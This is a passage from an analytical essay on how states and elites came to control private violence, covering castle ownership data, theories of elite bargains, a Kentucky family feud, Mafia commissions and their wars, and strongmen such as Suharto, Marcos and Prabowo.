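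Desierto and Koyama think private castles disappeared because of military technology rather than the growing power of the state. New fortifications could resist cannon, but they cost far more than medieval castles and needed larger garrisons. The papal government planned eighteen bastions around Rome but gave up in 1542, after one had cost 44,000 ducats. In France the number of royal master gunners rose from 40 in 1469 to at least 275 in 1541, and the crown's yearly need for gunpowder grew twenty-five-fold between 1442 and 1544. Mangini and Petroff (2022), who collected data on fortifications in more than 6,000 European cities, argue that these costs also favoured large states over small ones. A large state could fortify its border and leave the towns inside it unwalled, while allied cities would argue over who should pay for the walls.

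Cannon explain the loss of private castles better than the loss of private retainers, because they did not make it harder to hire a hundred men. The technology also did not determine who would own the guns. Kings and princes gained most where they could raise enough tax to outspend everyone else, and laws against private force began to work once they did.

### Counting the king's castles

Historians had long told this story from chronicles and laws, without a way to compare countries or date the change precisely. In *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State*, Cappelen and Hariri (2022) proposed measuring the change by the share of a territory's castles that the crown controlled. Max Weber defined a state as an organisation with a monopoly on force. By that definition, the crown's share should rise towards 100 per cent as the state forms.

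The data come from the Castle Project, which Hariri led at the University of Copenhagen from 2017 to 2023. Researchers collected castle locations from national registries, drew a sample and recorded who owned each castle year by year. They then added up the results for each kingdom or principality. The published version, *The State and the Monopolization of Violence* (2026), covers 1000 to 1700. Cappelen and Hariri compared the measure with historians' accounts of Denmark, Sweden and England and found that the two agreed well.

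Desierto and Koyama calculate from these data that the crown held about 24 per cent of castles in England and 8 per cent in France from 1088 to 1500. The highest share they find is 39 per cent, in Castile. These figures include castles that the king's representatives held for him. A separate count of English castles in 1154 gives 18 per cent.

The French crown held the smallest share of castles but came out of the fifteenth century much stronger than the English crown, which suggests a weakness in the measure. The measure is also harder to interpret after castles lost their military value. In 1609 the English treasury listed 60 royal castles and described nearly all of them as ruined or decayed. Counting them would make the crown look well armed, when it had let them decay because it no longer needed them. The share of castles is therefore probably more useful for tracking changes within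 one country before cannon became common than for comparing countries or studying the seventeenth century.

Cappelen and Hariri have also used castle ownership to study why some crowns gained more control than others. In *No Centralization Without Population*, Cappelen (2024) finds that areas where the Black Death killed more people later had a smaller share of crown castles, probably because rulers with fewer subjects had less to tax. The gap lasted for centuries. In *Taking out the church, bringing in the state*, Cappelen and Hariri argue that rulers who were already strong were more likely to adopt the Protestant Reformation, because confronting the Church was harder for weak rulers. They argue that adopting it made these rulers even stronger and less dependent on their subjects, which helped lead to absolute monarchy. Both papers suggest that disarmament depended on a ruler's resources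 as well as on what he offered the nobles.

Stronger states also seem to have been safer for the people at the top. Baten, Keywood and Wamser find that in Europe, from AD 500 onwards, fewer rulers were killed where states had more control over their territory. Causation could run either way, since a king who survives has more time to build an administration. Killings of kings are only a rough guide to how often nobles killed one another.

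### Why armed elites might accept a common law

In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that nobody has had a monopoly on force in most societies since the first states. In their account, the people who could start a war have kept the peace because they share rents, meaning income from privileges that others do not have, such as the sole right to trade in wool or to collect a tax. Fighting would interrupt that income, so each of them can believe that the others would rather not fight. North and his colleagues call this a limited access order, because the rents exist only while most people are shut out.

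Suppose two lords each earn 60 from land and 40 from a trade monopoly that stops when they fight. The stronger lord has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and the winner takes both estates. Attacking would bring him 84 on average (70 per cent of 120), less than the 100 he earns in peace. Now suppose the king lets anyone enter the trade, and competition wipes out the monopoly profit. Peace then earns him only 60, so he gains on average by attacking if the war costs him less than 24.

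On this theory, rulers who give monopolies to powerful armed men may be doing so to keep the peace. A reformer who abolishes the monopolies and opens the economy to competition before these men are disarmed may therefore start a war.

North and his colleagues give three conditions under which elites can move safely to impersonal rules.

- Courts apply the same law to every member of the elite, so that a privilege that depended on the king's favour becomes a right its holder can defend or sell.
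- Organisations outlive the people who run them. A company survives its founders, and a government honours the debts and promises of its predecessors.
- One political authority controls all the armed forces, and no faction of the elite controls that authority alone.

Once elites deal with one another on these terms, they may find it profitable to extend the same rights to other people. For example, a merchant can sell shares in a company more easily if strangers can also buy them. North and his colleagues think that Britain, France and the United States completed the change during the nineteenth century, and that only about 15 per cent of the world's people lived in such open societies when they were writing.

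Critics most often object that the theory describes the change better than it explains it. A country whose courts bind the powerful and whose army obeys a lawful government has already solved most of the problem, and the three conditions do not explain why a ruler who controlled the army would let a court overrule him. The theory also leaves little room for pressure from below, although strikes, revolts and the fear of revolution helped to widen the right to vote. These objections are sound, but they do not refute the claim about the order of events. The third condition, lawful control of the army, must come before or with open competition, because once competition is open, rents no longer give armed men a reason to keep the peace.

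### The Garrards and the Whites

Rich families in the mountains of eastern Kentucky were still using armed followers to fight their feuds in the 1890s, four centuries after the German ban. Winters counts such families among his warring oligarchs. In *Violence and Local State Formation*, Blee and Billings (1996) used court records to study one of the longest of these feuds and reached a rather different view.

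The feud took place in Clay County, where a few families had grown rich by making salt with slave labour. In 1860 the ten wealthiest residents, all slave owners, had estates averaging $45,890, 53 times the county average. The Garrards and the Whites fell out over a murder trial in the 1840s, during a national depression that had left the salt makers suing one another for debts. They fought on and off until 1901.

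Three attorneys found that the feuding families went to court constantly, contrary to the popular explanation that mountain people were too isolated to know the law or too proud to use it. To test that explanation, they spent more than 2,000 hours reading over 1,000 cases connected with the feud and summarising 395 others for comparison. In the 1890s alone, the Whites took part in 176 civil cases and the Garrards in 234. The Johnsons, a large family of small farmers in a remote part of the county, had 37 in almost a century.

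The courts also worked fairly well, so the families did not need gunmen to collect debts or prove they owned land. The attorneys found procedural irregularities in only five cases. Even in the autumn of 1899, when the violence was at its worst, members of the two factions were selling land to each other and recording the deeds.

Blee and Billings conclude that the Whites and the Garrards were fighting for control of the county government. Timber and coal companies had started buying land, and its average price rose from 94 cents an acre in 1880 to $5.18 in 1891, then fell by a third in three years. The sheriff, treasurer and assessor could decide how much tax each landowner paid. The Whites were Republicans in a mainly Republican county and held most of these offices. The Garrards controlled the local bank.

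The county then ran out of money. A Garrard serving as treasurer apparently embezzled the tax receipts, and a sheriff allied with the Whites later failed to hand over the taxes he had collected. The county had to borrow from the Garrards' bank, which tried to pay its taxes with the county's unpaid debts. Sheriff William White responded by auctioning the bank's $875 safe to collect a $100 tax bill. A member of a family allied with the Garrards later murdered White. After Gilbert Garrard lost the 1898 election for sheriff to Beverly White, the county divided into armed camps.

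The courts were also somewhat biased. Results are known for 20 suits that the White side brought against the Garrard side in the 1890s. The White side won 16 and settled the other four. The Garrard side won six of the 11 suits it brought, lost three and settled two. These numbers are small, and some claims may have been stronger than others, but the results may help explain why the Garrards did not want to leave the county's offices to their rivals.

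Winters's label of "warring oligarchy" fits how the families behaved in the worst years, when both sides had armed men and neither the county nor the state militia could stop them. But Clay County lacked the usual cause of a warring oligarchy, which is that owners have nobody else to enforce their claims. The families' conflict caused the courts to break down in the 1840s and again in 1899, not the reverse. The state had taken over the protection of property, but the Whites had captured the local part of the state, so the Garrards were in more danger of losing money to it.

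Winters's explanation may fit the Hatfields and McCoys better. The historian Altina Waller found that both families tried the courts before they turned to violence, but they lived on opposite sides of a state border, so no single court could settle their quarrel. Blee and Billings think Waller is too generous to the courts, which rich litigants often used to harass their enemies. In either case, the violence arose because the state was not fully developed. The Clay County feud officially ended after a gun battle at the courthouse, when a newly arrived judge negotiated a truce.

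### Fighting over taxes

Winters argues that in a civil oligarchy the rich spend almost all their political resources on income defence, or keeping their incomes from being taxed. The US federal income tax began in 1913 with a top rate of 7 per cent. The top rate reached 94 per cent in 1944 and is now 37 per cent.

Winters returned to the subject in *The Blind Spot* (2026), a book about how oligarchs get their way in democracies. Prospect's review summarises his account of a "Wealth Defense Industry" that American tax lawyers built in the 1970s. The lawyers hid money in structures too complicated to untangle, lobbied for secrecy and placed colleagues in government departments.

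In one of Winters's examples, Richard Jaffe, an investigator at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), obtained a Bahamas bank's secret client list in 1973. The list included many prominent Americans. Winters says a tax lawyer named Donald Alexander took over the IRS that year, cut its intelligence budget and stopped all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against oligarchs that were nearly ready for trial.

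The same fight continues over company records. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell the government who really owns them. Winters told Democracy Now! in May 2026 that the Treasury had gutted the law in March 2025 by exempting 99.9 per cent of the companies it covered.

Prospect cites an IRS estimate that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of the tax they owed for 2022. The figure is a poor measure of what the richest are hiding, because it covers all taxpayers and includes honest mistakes and late payments. It also leaves out what oligarchs save legally by persuading Congress to lower their taxes, which may matter more.

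Singapore, the other civil oligarchy in Winters's *Oligarchy*, shows that the bargain does not require competitive politics. One party has governed since 1959, but the courts enforce contracts and property rights reliably, and rich foreigners move money there partly for that reason. The rich also have less to fight about, because the top rate of income tax is 24 per cent, there is no general tax on capital gains, and the government abolished its inheritance tax in 2008. Singapore is a difficult case for North and his colleagues, who expect open markets and open political competition to depend on each other in the long run.

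### Fortunes without soldiers

Winters uses two ratios to show how large fortunes have become under this arrangement. He told Democracy Now! that the richest senators in imperial Rome had about 16,000 times as much wealth as the average person, who was a slave or a small farmer. In the United States, the average member of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans has about 140,000 times as much as the median person. Prospect puts the American ratio at 136,000 for 2024 and specifies that the Roman figure is an average for the top 600.

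The Forbes 400 are a smaller share of the population than the 600 Roman oligarchs were. If the Roman Empire had about 60 million people, its oligarchs were one person in 100,000, while the Forbes 400 are about one American in 850,000. An American group with the same share as the Roman one would have about 3,400 members. Their average fortune would be smaller than that of the Forbes 400, because the group would include people too poor for the list.

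The ratio also depends on who counts as the ordinary person. Forbes put the total wealth of its 400 at $5.4 trillion in 2024, an average of $13.5 billion each, so a ratio of 136,000 implies that the typical American had about $99,000. The median family had $192,900 in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, and using that figure would cut the ratio to about 70,000. The Roman ratio is much less certain because nobody surveyed the belongings of slaves and farmers, so historians have to estimate them. The gap is probably wider in the United States today than it was in Rome, but how much wider depends on these choices.

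Neither ratio measures the power to use force. Pompey raised three legions in a region where his family owned land, whereas the richest Americans, including those who own AI companies, have security guards but no armies. Desierto and Koyama compare today's offshore tax shelters to medieval castles, since both keep wealth where a government cannot easily find or seize it. They add that a baron could also use his castle as a base for attacking the king, while a Cayman Islands company gives its owner no way to attack a government.

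## Mafia commissions: a court among armed bosses since 1931

A Mafia boss who runs illegal gambling cannot sue a business partner who cheats him, as other rich Americans can, so he protects his income with his own gunmen. From 1931, the bosses of the leading American families had a court of their own, called the Commission, to settle quarrels that might otherwise have led to war. The Sicilian Mafia set up a similar body in 1957.

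Winters counts both as ruling oligarchies because the bosses governed jointly through a body they sat on themselves. They were armed oligarchies because every boss kept his own killers. In his chapter on ruling oligarchies, Winters argues that oligarchs who cooperated successfully also changed how they supplied force, which made them less dangerous to one another. The Mafia bosses did not. A boss who lost a vote still had as many men as before, and the others could enforce the decision only by sending theirs. On this reasoning, a commission should be less stable than a senate whose members have mostly disarmed.

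Mafia bosses fit the label "oligarch" imperfectly, since much of their income came with their position, but we can still ask who supplied the force and who could punish whom.

### The New York war of 1930–31

*Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson 2022) reconstructs the American system mainly from FBI reports written between 1959 and 1977, which the government began to declassify in 1998. The American Mafia, or La Cosa Nostra, had as many as 26 families in the mid-twentieth century. Members of a family were not necessarily relatives. They elected a boss, who appointed captains, and each captain led a crew of 8 to 20 soldiers. The soldiers found their own ways to make money, mostly gambling and lending at illegal rates, and passed a share up to their captain and boss. One informant put the share at ten per cent.

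The New York families mostly ran their affairs separately until 1930, when Joe Masseria and Salvatore Maranzano, who led rival groups, went to war. Newspapers covered the murders, and the public was outraged. According to an FBI informant, the police told Masseria to end the fighting or they would arrest everyone, and he stopped ordering attacks. His lieutenant Lucky Luciano had him killed in April 1931. Maranzano then proclaimed himself boss of all the bosses, and Luciano had him killed that September.

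The survivors did not replace Maranzano. They agreed to stay out of one another's territory and created the Commission to settle disputes between families. Thompson describes it as a panel of nine bosses, five of them from New York, who decided by majority vote. A former boss later testified that the Commission had no authority over whom a family killed or did business with.

### From complaint to ruling

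Many of the rules were meant to keep quarrels from turning violent. A member could be killed for hitting another member. Only a boss could authorise a murder. Members could not compete with one another's businesses, use bombs, or kill police officers, journalists or politicians. In 1935 the Mafia killed the bootlegger Dutch Schultz because he was planning to murder the prosecutor Thomas Dewey.

Disputes were still common, partly because members could not write their agreements down. A soldier with a grievance had to tell his captain, who tried to settle it with the other man's captain. If that failed, the boss could call a trial, known as a sit-down. A captain usually spoke for each side, the boss asked questions, and nobody could leave until it was over, normally within a few hours. The boss also considered intent, and might excuse a man who had robbed someone without knowing the victim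 was a fellow member.

Carl Rizzo and the brothers Sam and Joseph Brocato, all soldiers in Buffalo's Magaddino family, ran a lending business together. Rizzo complained that the Brocatos had not repaid money they owed him. Their boss, Steve Magaddino, held a trial and ruled within two days of hearing about the dispute. In 1956, American state courts took an average of six and a half months just to bring a non-jury case to trial. Thompson thinks the bosses had to be quick because a quarrel could turn violent within hours.

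Magaddino could do this because all three men belonged to his family. A boss had no authority over another family's members. In Philadelphia, a member named Jimmy had a dispute with Sam, who belonged to another family but was a close friend of the Philadelphia boss, Angelo Bruno. Jimmy doubted that Bruno would be fair, so he approached Bruno through an intermediary. Bruno told Sam that he could only advise him. The dispute could go next to the Commission, but Bruno pressed the two men to settle because taking it there would make everyone look "ridiculous". Thompson does not report how the quarrel ended, so the case is better evidence that bosses wanted to avoid the Commission than that the Commission judged well.

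A member could also appeal to the Commission against his own boss's ruling. Thompson argues that this made bosses rule more fairly, since a reversal would embarrass them. But the appeal had to go through the boss himself, which must have discouraged many soldiers.

Punishments ranged from censure to death, and a boss chose the men to carry out each execution. Unlike Genoa's podestà, who brought his own soldiers, the Commission relied entirely on the families' gunmen.

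### Why bosses restrained one another

Thompson attributes the system to police attention. A killing could benefit the man who ordered it, but the investigation that followed hurt every member, because they all needed to work unnoticed. Each man therefore had a reason to use more violence than was good for the group.

Suppose there are five families, and one boss can take over a gambling business worth 40 by killing the rival who runs it. The police respond with raids that cost each family 15. The killer's family still gains 25, while the other four lose a total of 60, and one of them also loses the business. If punishing the killer costs 20, a family that lost only 15 may not do it alone. Four families sharing the cost would pay 5 each, which is worth it if it prevents another round of raids. Killing the rival is unprofitable if the boss expects the punishment to cost him more than 25.

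Inside a family, the boss had the most to lose from an investigation. If an investigation costs 100 members $10 each and the boss takes ten per cent of their income, he loses $100, while each member, who keeps the other ninety per cent, loses $9. Bosses also worried about violence in other families. In a conversation the FBI recorded, the New England boss Raymond Patriarca complained that Lawrence Gallo, a violent member of a New York family, would put everyone in danger and had to go.

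Thompson also uses the timing of these courts as evidence. The American bosses created theirs soon after the police threatened Masseria. The clans of the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south of mainland Italy, had long settled quarrels by blood feud, and even their most respected members had no right to intervene. Bribing officials and frightening witnesses was easier there than in the United States, so the clans had less need to avoid notice. They set up a coordinating body in 1991, after a war that killed about 700 people and drew the attention of magistrates. Clans then had to bring disputes to this body before using violence, and feuds declined greatly.

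The same dates also fit the simpler explanation that the bosses were tired of losing men and money. Thompson replies that the Calabrian clans feuded for decades without building a court, so these losses alone cannot have led them to build one. But the war that ended in 1991 killed three times as many people as the clans' previous war, which killed 233, so fighting had become deadlier as well as more visible. Thompson (2024), in *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia*, lists wasted resources and destruction alongside police attention. This broader explanation is easier to defend because the evidence cannot separate the three factors.

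### Killings the Commission did not prevent

Much of the evidence that the system worked comes from bosses, who had reason to praise it. Joseph Bonanno, who led a New York family for over thirty years, wrote that business disputes in his family rarely became violent. But in 1963 other bosses learned of a plan to murder two of them, Carlo Gambino and Tommy Lucchese, and blamed Bonanno, who denied it. The Commission summoned him, and when he did not come, it removed him and recognised a new boss. His family split, and the two factions fought until he retired to Arizona in 1968.

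The Commission did better than Genoa's consuls, who never managed to punish a leading clan. It removed one of its own members, and the other families stayed out of the fighting. But enforcing the decision took about four years.

The worst fighting in New York after 1931 took place inside families. The Profaci family, later called the Colombo family, fought internal wars in the early 1960s and early 1990s. The Commission normally left a family's affairs to its boss, but this did little to resolve disputes over who the boss should be.

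The rules also did not bind outsiders. In Miami in 1967, a Gambino soldier named Tommy Altamura asked permission to kill Tony Esperti, a criminal who worked with the Mafia but was not a member. His superiors refused because there had been too many murders there recently. Soon afterwards, Esperti shot Altamura dead in front of six witnesses.

Thompson also points out that even the FBI doubted in the early 1950s that a national Mafia existed. This suggests that the bosses kept out of sight, although the FBI had put little effort into looking for them.

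Joseph Valachi, a Mafia soldier who testified to the US Senate in 1963, wrote that New York's bosses held sit-downs almost every day. He thought these meetings prevented constant killing, at least until some boss "goes crazy" and tries to rule every family. One boss in Sicily succeeded in ruling every family there.

### How the Corleonesi captured the Sicilian Commission

Leading Sicilian bosses had long met occasionally to discuss disputes. In 1957 they turned these meetings into a permanent commission to settle conflicts and control the use of violence. Thompson connects the date with heroin, because a 1956 American law greatly increased prison sentences for drug dealing and the Bonanno family encouraged the Sicilians to take on more of the trade, which made secrecy more valuable to them. The first commission broke up in 1963 during a war among Palermo's bosses, after a car bomb killed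 seven policemen and soldiers and the state responded with mass arrests.

The bosses rebuilt the commission in the 1970s. Gaetano Badalamenti presided, and his main allies were Stefano Bontate and Salvatore Inzerillo, who led powerful families in Palermo. Luciano Leggio, and later Salvatore Riina, represented Corleone, an inland hill town. The Corleonesi had fewer men in the city and a smaller share of the heroin trade, so open war would have been very risky for them then.

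Riina instead prepared by secretly winning over men in other bosses' families. A Mafia family is not a blood family, as Dickie explains in *Cosa Nostra* (2004), so many members had no kinship with their boss to keep them loyal. In 1975 the Corleonesi kidnapped Luigi Corleo, the father-in-law of a rich tax collector who was close to Bontate and Badalamenti. Neither boss could free Corleo or even recover his body, and the Commission punished nobody, which showed Riina how much he could get away with. In 1978 the Commission expelled Badalamenti, and Riina's ally Michele Greco took his place. Riina's side could now use the Commission's authority against its rivals.

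Riina's gunmen shot Bontate in April 1981 and Inzerillo in May. Some of their followers then went to meetings with men they thought were friends and never came back. The killing went on until 1983, and several hundred people died, mostly on the losing side. Members of that side often did not know which of their colleagues were working for Riina. Riina filled the vacant places with loyal men. The Commission survived, but its members now depended on him, so by Winters's tests it had moved close to a sultanistic oligarchy.

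A court of armed members can restrain an aggressor only while most of them are willing to fight him. Riina secured a majority before he attacked. This was easier because the same bosses kept their seats on the Commission for years, so he knew whose support he needed. Venice's patricians had drawn lots to prevent this kind of preparation.

Some of the losers turned to the state. Tommaso Buscetta, whose two sons disappeared during the war, described the Commission to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone in 1984. His testimony helped a Palermo court convict more than 300 mafiosi in 1987, and Italy's highest court upheld most of the convictions in January 1992. The Mafia murdered Falcone that spring and his colleague Paolo Borsellino two months later. The police arrested Riina in January 1993.

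### Counting the killings

*How Do Mafias Organize?* (Catino, 2014) compares the Sicilian Cosa Nostra, the 'Ndrangheta and the Camorra, a loose collection of clans around Naples. Catino distinguishes vertical mafias, which have a higher body that coordinates the families, from horizontal ones, which do not. The vertical mafias killed fewer people in ordinary disputes but attacked more officials and other prominent people. These findings are compatible because bosses who can act together can use that ability both to stop feuds and to plan campaigns against judges.

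Mafia killings in Calabria averaged 2.6 a year per 100,000 residents from 1983 to 2012, according to Catino's figures. The 'Ndrangheta had no coordinating body for the first eight of those years. Thompson compares Calabria's rate with 0.43 in New York City between 1970 and 2003. The sixfold gap exaggerates the difference, because Thompson considers the American Mafia and the 'Ndrangheta similar in size, but New York had about 7.5 million residents and Calabria about two million. The rates work out to roughly 32 killings a year in New York and 52 in Calabria.

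Catino also counts at least 231 officials and other prominent people whom Sicilian mafiosi have murdered since the second half of the nineteenth century. The count starts long before the Sicilian Commission existed, so it cannot measure the Commission's effect. The American bosses were also well coordinated, yet they banned such murders because they expected the state to retaliate fiercely. Coordination seems to have made it easier to carry out either policy, whether ordering such attacks or banning them, and the state's likely response helps explain which one the bosses chose.

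More recent figures support part of Catino's argument. *Governance and trade* (Aziani and Calderoni, 2026) uses press reports to identify 343 mafia killings in Italy between 2014 and 2024, with yearly totals close to official ones. It links 175 of the killings to drugs and counts these by region. The last column below divides those counts by each region's approximate population.

| Region | Main groups | Drug-related mafia killings, 2014–2024 | Per million residents |
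|---|---|---|---|
| Campania | Camorra | 102 | 18 |
| Apulia | Several separate groups | 50 | 13 |
| Calabria | 'Ndrangheta | 10 | 5 |
| Sicily | Cosa Nostra | 6 | 1 |

Most of the drug-related killings came from fights between clans, usually over street-level dealing. Aziani and Calderoni think wholesalers kill less often because they depend on a few long-term partners and do not want to interrupt supply. Genoa's clans showed similar restraint while they still had joint ventures to lose.

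The low numbers in Sicily and Calabria are consistent with Catino's view that coordinated mafias have fewer ordinary killings. None of the 343 killings in these years was clearly political, so they don't support his other finding, about attacks on officials. Aziani and Calderoni suggest that political murders provoke too strong a reaction and that mafias may not need them once they have corrupt arrangements with politicians.

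Sicily is also a weaker example than it looks, because it had very few killings even when its Commission was not working. According to Italian prosecutors, the Palermo Commission did not meet between Riina's arrest in 1993 and May 2018, and that December the police arrested the men who had revived it. The low number of killings is probably due in large part to decades of arrests.

### When there is no state above

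All these bosses lived under a state that could arrest any of them, and Thompson's explanation depends on that. Without police, the killer's family in the five-family example would gain the full 40, and the three uninvolved families would lose nothing. Only the victim's family would have a reason to punish the killer, and the result would be a feud.

The bosses also had allies in the state. Schneider (2018) considers close ties to parts of the state a feature of any powerful mafia. Bonanno's son Salvatore wrote that one purpose of the American Commission was to protect the families' arrangement with politicians, who would have to crack down if bodies kept appearing in the streets. The bosses therefore shared a privilege that they would lose by fighting, like the armed elites in the theory of North and his colleagues.

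The threat from the state could restrain the bosses only if none of them used the state against the others, as Siena's nobles had used Charles IV. The Mafia's code of silence, *omertà*, helped prevent this because members usually murdered informers. Buscetta broke the code after Riina's faction destroyed his.

In 1986 American prosecutors convicted the bosses of three New York families on racketeering charges that treated the Commission as a criminal enterprise. By sitting together as a court, the bosses had helped prove they belonged to one organisation. Finckenauer, in *La Cosa Nostra in the United States*, writes that law enforcement has severely crippled the American families.

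Courts like the Commission are uncommon among other criminal groups. Reuter and Paoli (2020) find that Mexican and Colombian traffickers only occasionally settle disputes in the underworld. The PCC, a Brazilian gang that began in São Paulo's prisons, comes closer to having such a court. Many of the Mexican and Colombian traffickers have had less to fear from the police than New York's bosses did, which fits Thompson's explanation, but they also differ from those bosses in many other ways.

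None of these groups shows what armed bosses would do with no state above them. Bosses without a state would need some other loss that falls on all of them when any two fight, such as a war that draws in everyone's allies or a halt to the whole group's trade. Franconia's feuding nobles faced no such loss from most of their wars, because the villages bore much of the damage. Even rivals who shared such a risk would have to notice if a member was secretly gathering a majority. Riina did this while he sat with the men he was planning to kill.

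## Strongmen over other oligarchs, 1965–2026

Once Salvatore Riina had filled the Sicilian Commission with his own men, its members could hardly go to war with one another without his permission. National rulers in sultanistic oligarchies have controlled their richest subjects in much the same way. The term "sultanistic" goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and in the 1970s the political scientist Juan Linz applied it to a type of dictatorship. Chehabi and Linz treat Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic as the model case in *Theory of sultanism*.

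Such a ruler uses "coercive and material power to control fear and rewards", in Winters's words, quoted in La Vie des idées. Suppose he has 1,000 soldiers and ten magnates have 50 each. A magnate who seizes his neighbour's mine will soon lose it, so he pays his 50 men for no gain. Even together, the ten magnates would be outnumbered two to one.

The ruler also hands out licences, loans and contracts, which gives the magnates a reason to compete for his favour instead of fighting over territory. He settles their disputes himself and can stop protecting any of them at any time. A magnate who loses the ruler's favour has no independent court to turn to and, once he has dismissed his armed men, no way to fight.

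### Why a ruler might protect what he could take

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a ruler this strong might not take everything. Roving bandits steal whatever they find and move on, so people stop producing much worth stealing. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and expects to stay there, does better by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves out. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed the bandits who had been robbing them.

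Suppose a district produces 100 a year. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 once and nothing afterwards, because nobody plants again. One who takes 40 per cent gets 40 every year and has collected more by the third. He also has a reason to spend money on the district. A road that costs 10 pays for itself once it has added 25 to output, since he collects 40 per cent of that.

On the same figures, the argument fails for a ruler who expects to lose power within two years, because he gains by taking everything. Olson thought hereditary succession helped, because a king whose son will inherit cares about the distant future.

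Even a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time may rob individual owners. If he takes a sugar mill from one family and gives it to a friend, the mill may produce as much as before, and he has gained an ally. Olson's argument therefore explains why a strongman would protect production more fully than it explains why he would protect any particular rich person. North and his colleagues add that Olson treats the ruler as a single actor who already has a monopoly on force, whereas real rulers depend on supporters who might turn against them.

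### Suharto and Marcos

General Suharto took control of Indonesia after a failed coup in October 1965. Over the following months the army and its allies killed at least half a million people they accused of being communists. Suharto had no class of armed magnates to defeat. According to Winters, Suharto created the country's oligarchs almost from nothing, and they were unarmed from the start. Many of the richest were ethnic Chinese, whom prejudice largely kept out of high office. They were useful clients because they could grow very rich without becoming rivals for the presidency.

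Winters compares Suharto to a Mafia godfather who could break anyone, however rich. His protection was valuable partly because the courts offered so little. President Sukarno and General Nasution had ruined a fairly independent legal system before Suharto took power, and Suharto made sure it did not recover. Anyone with a large fortune to defend needed access to him or someone close to him.

Ferdinand Marcos, elected president of the Philippines in 1965, faced landowning families who had become oligarchs in the nineteenth century, under Spanish rule. Many of them kept private armies. Marcos declared martial law in September 1972, and his soldiers began collecting privately owned guns. *Martial Law in the Philippines* attributes a fall in murder and cattle-rustling partly to the collection of these guns.

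Marcos then plundered some of the families he had disarmed. Martial Law Chronicles Project's *The Fall of the Dictatorship* names Eugenio Lopez Jr., publisher of the *Manila Chronicle*, among the critics Marcos's government detained without charge. Hoping to free him, the Lopez family handed over Manila's electricity company, which they controlled, to a group linked to Marcos's brother-in-law for a small fraction of its value. Lopez remained a prisoner until he escaped in 1977.

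Other old families did well under Marcos, though his favour could divide a family. Eduardo Cojuangco became governor of Tarlac province in 1967 with Marcos's backing, and Anderson, in *Cacique Democracy and the Philippines*, counts him among Marcos's most notorious cronies. Cojuangco's cousin Corazon, who was married to the president's best-known opponent, Benigno Aquino, replaced Marcos in 1986.

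Suharto protected his oligarchs more broadly than Marcos did, until his children grew up and went into business. Winters describes the children and their associates as the most predatory group in the oligarchy. If one of them wanted a businessman's contract, he could no longer count on Suharto to defend it. Two generals, Benny Murdani and Prabowo Subianto, got into trouble with Suharto for complaining about this. Shortly before the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Suharto began preparing some of his children to succeed him. This meant that the people preying on Indonesia's rich might soon run the country, whereas in Olson's theory an heir gives a ruler more reason to protect property.

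Winters claims only that the oligarchs stood aside when the crisis and student protests threatened Suharto, who resigned in May 1998, not that they overthrew him. Mietzner finds Winters's description of the regime persuasive, though not entirely new. But Suharto's children had been taking over businesses for years before 1997 without bringing him down. Their behaviour may explain why so few rich Indonesians defended him, but the collapse of the currency better explains the timing of his fall.

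In the Philippines, Benigno Aquino was shot dead at Manila airport in August 1983 as soldiers escorted him from his plane. Foreign banks cut their lending, and many business leaders joined the protests. After a fraudulent election in February 1986, the defence minister and a senior general mutinied against Marcos, and huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. Colonel Balbas, whose howitzers could have hit the rebels, decided not to fire. The Martial Law Chronicles Project's *Forgotten heroes of 1986 Edsa revolt* treats this decision as a critical moment. Marcos still had more troops than the rebels, but he could not make enough of them attack.

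### Indonesia without Suharto

Nearly all of Indonesia's oligarchs kept their fortunes when Suharto fell. By 2010, Winters calculates, the 40 richest Indonesians had wealth equal to 10.3 per cent of the country's annual output. Free elections began in 1999, but no court was strong enough to restrain the oligarchs as Suharto had. They became wild again, buying police, prosecutors and judges. Winters argues that a popular uprising can remove a dictator and bring in elections, but does almost nothing to create courts that can restrain oligarchs.

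These oligarchs had no private armies, so they competed through parties, television stations and campaign money rather than going to war. In the Philippines, where some political families still had gunmen, rivals often murdered candidates. The comparison suggests that disarming the rich can prevent a good deal of violence even when the law is too weak to control them.

Money did not decide everything in Indonesia's new politics either. Mietzner estimated in 2012 that long-time party activists led about half of the parties. One such activist, Akbar Tanjung, had spent decades building support inside Golkar, Suharto's old party, and wealthy donors backed him because he was already popular there.

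Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law, became president in October 2024. In January 2025 he set up a task force, led by the defence minister and including soldiers, to reclaim state forest land that companies were using illegally. By October it had reported taking over more than three million hectares, an area about the size of Belgium, most of it planted with oil palm. It passed almost half of this land to Agrinas Palma Nusantara, a state company headed by a retired general. The task force also seized part of the large nickel mine at Weda Bay. In January 2026, after deadly floods in Sumatra, the government announced that it was revoking the permits of 28 companies, including the operator of the Martabe gold mine.

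Prabowo's government has also asked the rich for money. In 2025 Danantara, a new state investment fund, raised about 50 trillion rupiah ($3 billion) from "patriot bonds" aimed at Indonesian tycoons. The bonds paid 2 per cent interest, far below the market rate, so the buyers were probably seeking the government's goodwill.

Prabowo can therefore do serious damage to any one tycoon, but he has much less power than Suharto had. He governs with a coalition of parties, has to face voters in 2029 and cannot serve more than two terms. The seizures might be a step towards what Winters said Indonesia lacked, a state that enforces the law against its richest citizens. That depends on whether companies close to the president lose land on the same terms as everyone else. One reason to doubt it is that the state has given so much of the seized land to a company led by a retired general, instead of restoring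 the forest or selling the land openly.

### How militia leaders lost control of their presidents

Suharto and Marcos both started with an army, but the presidents who eventually dominated the militias in Georgia and Tajikistan started with no soldiers. Both countries had fallen into civil war as the Soviet Union broke up. *Warlord Politics After the Post-Soviet Wars* (Driscoll 2014) explains how these presidents came to dominate the militias.

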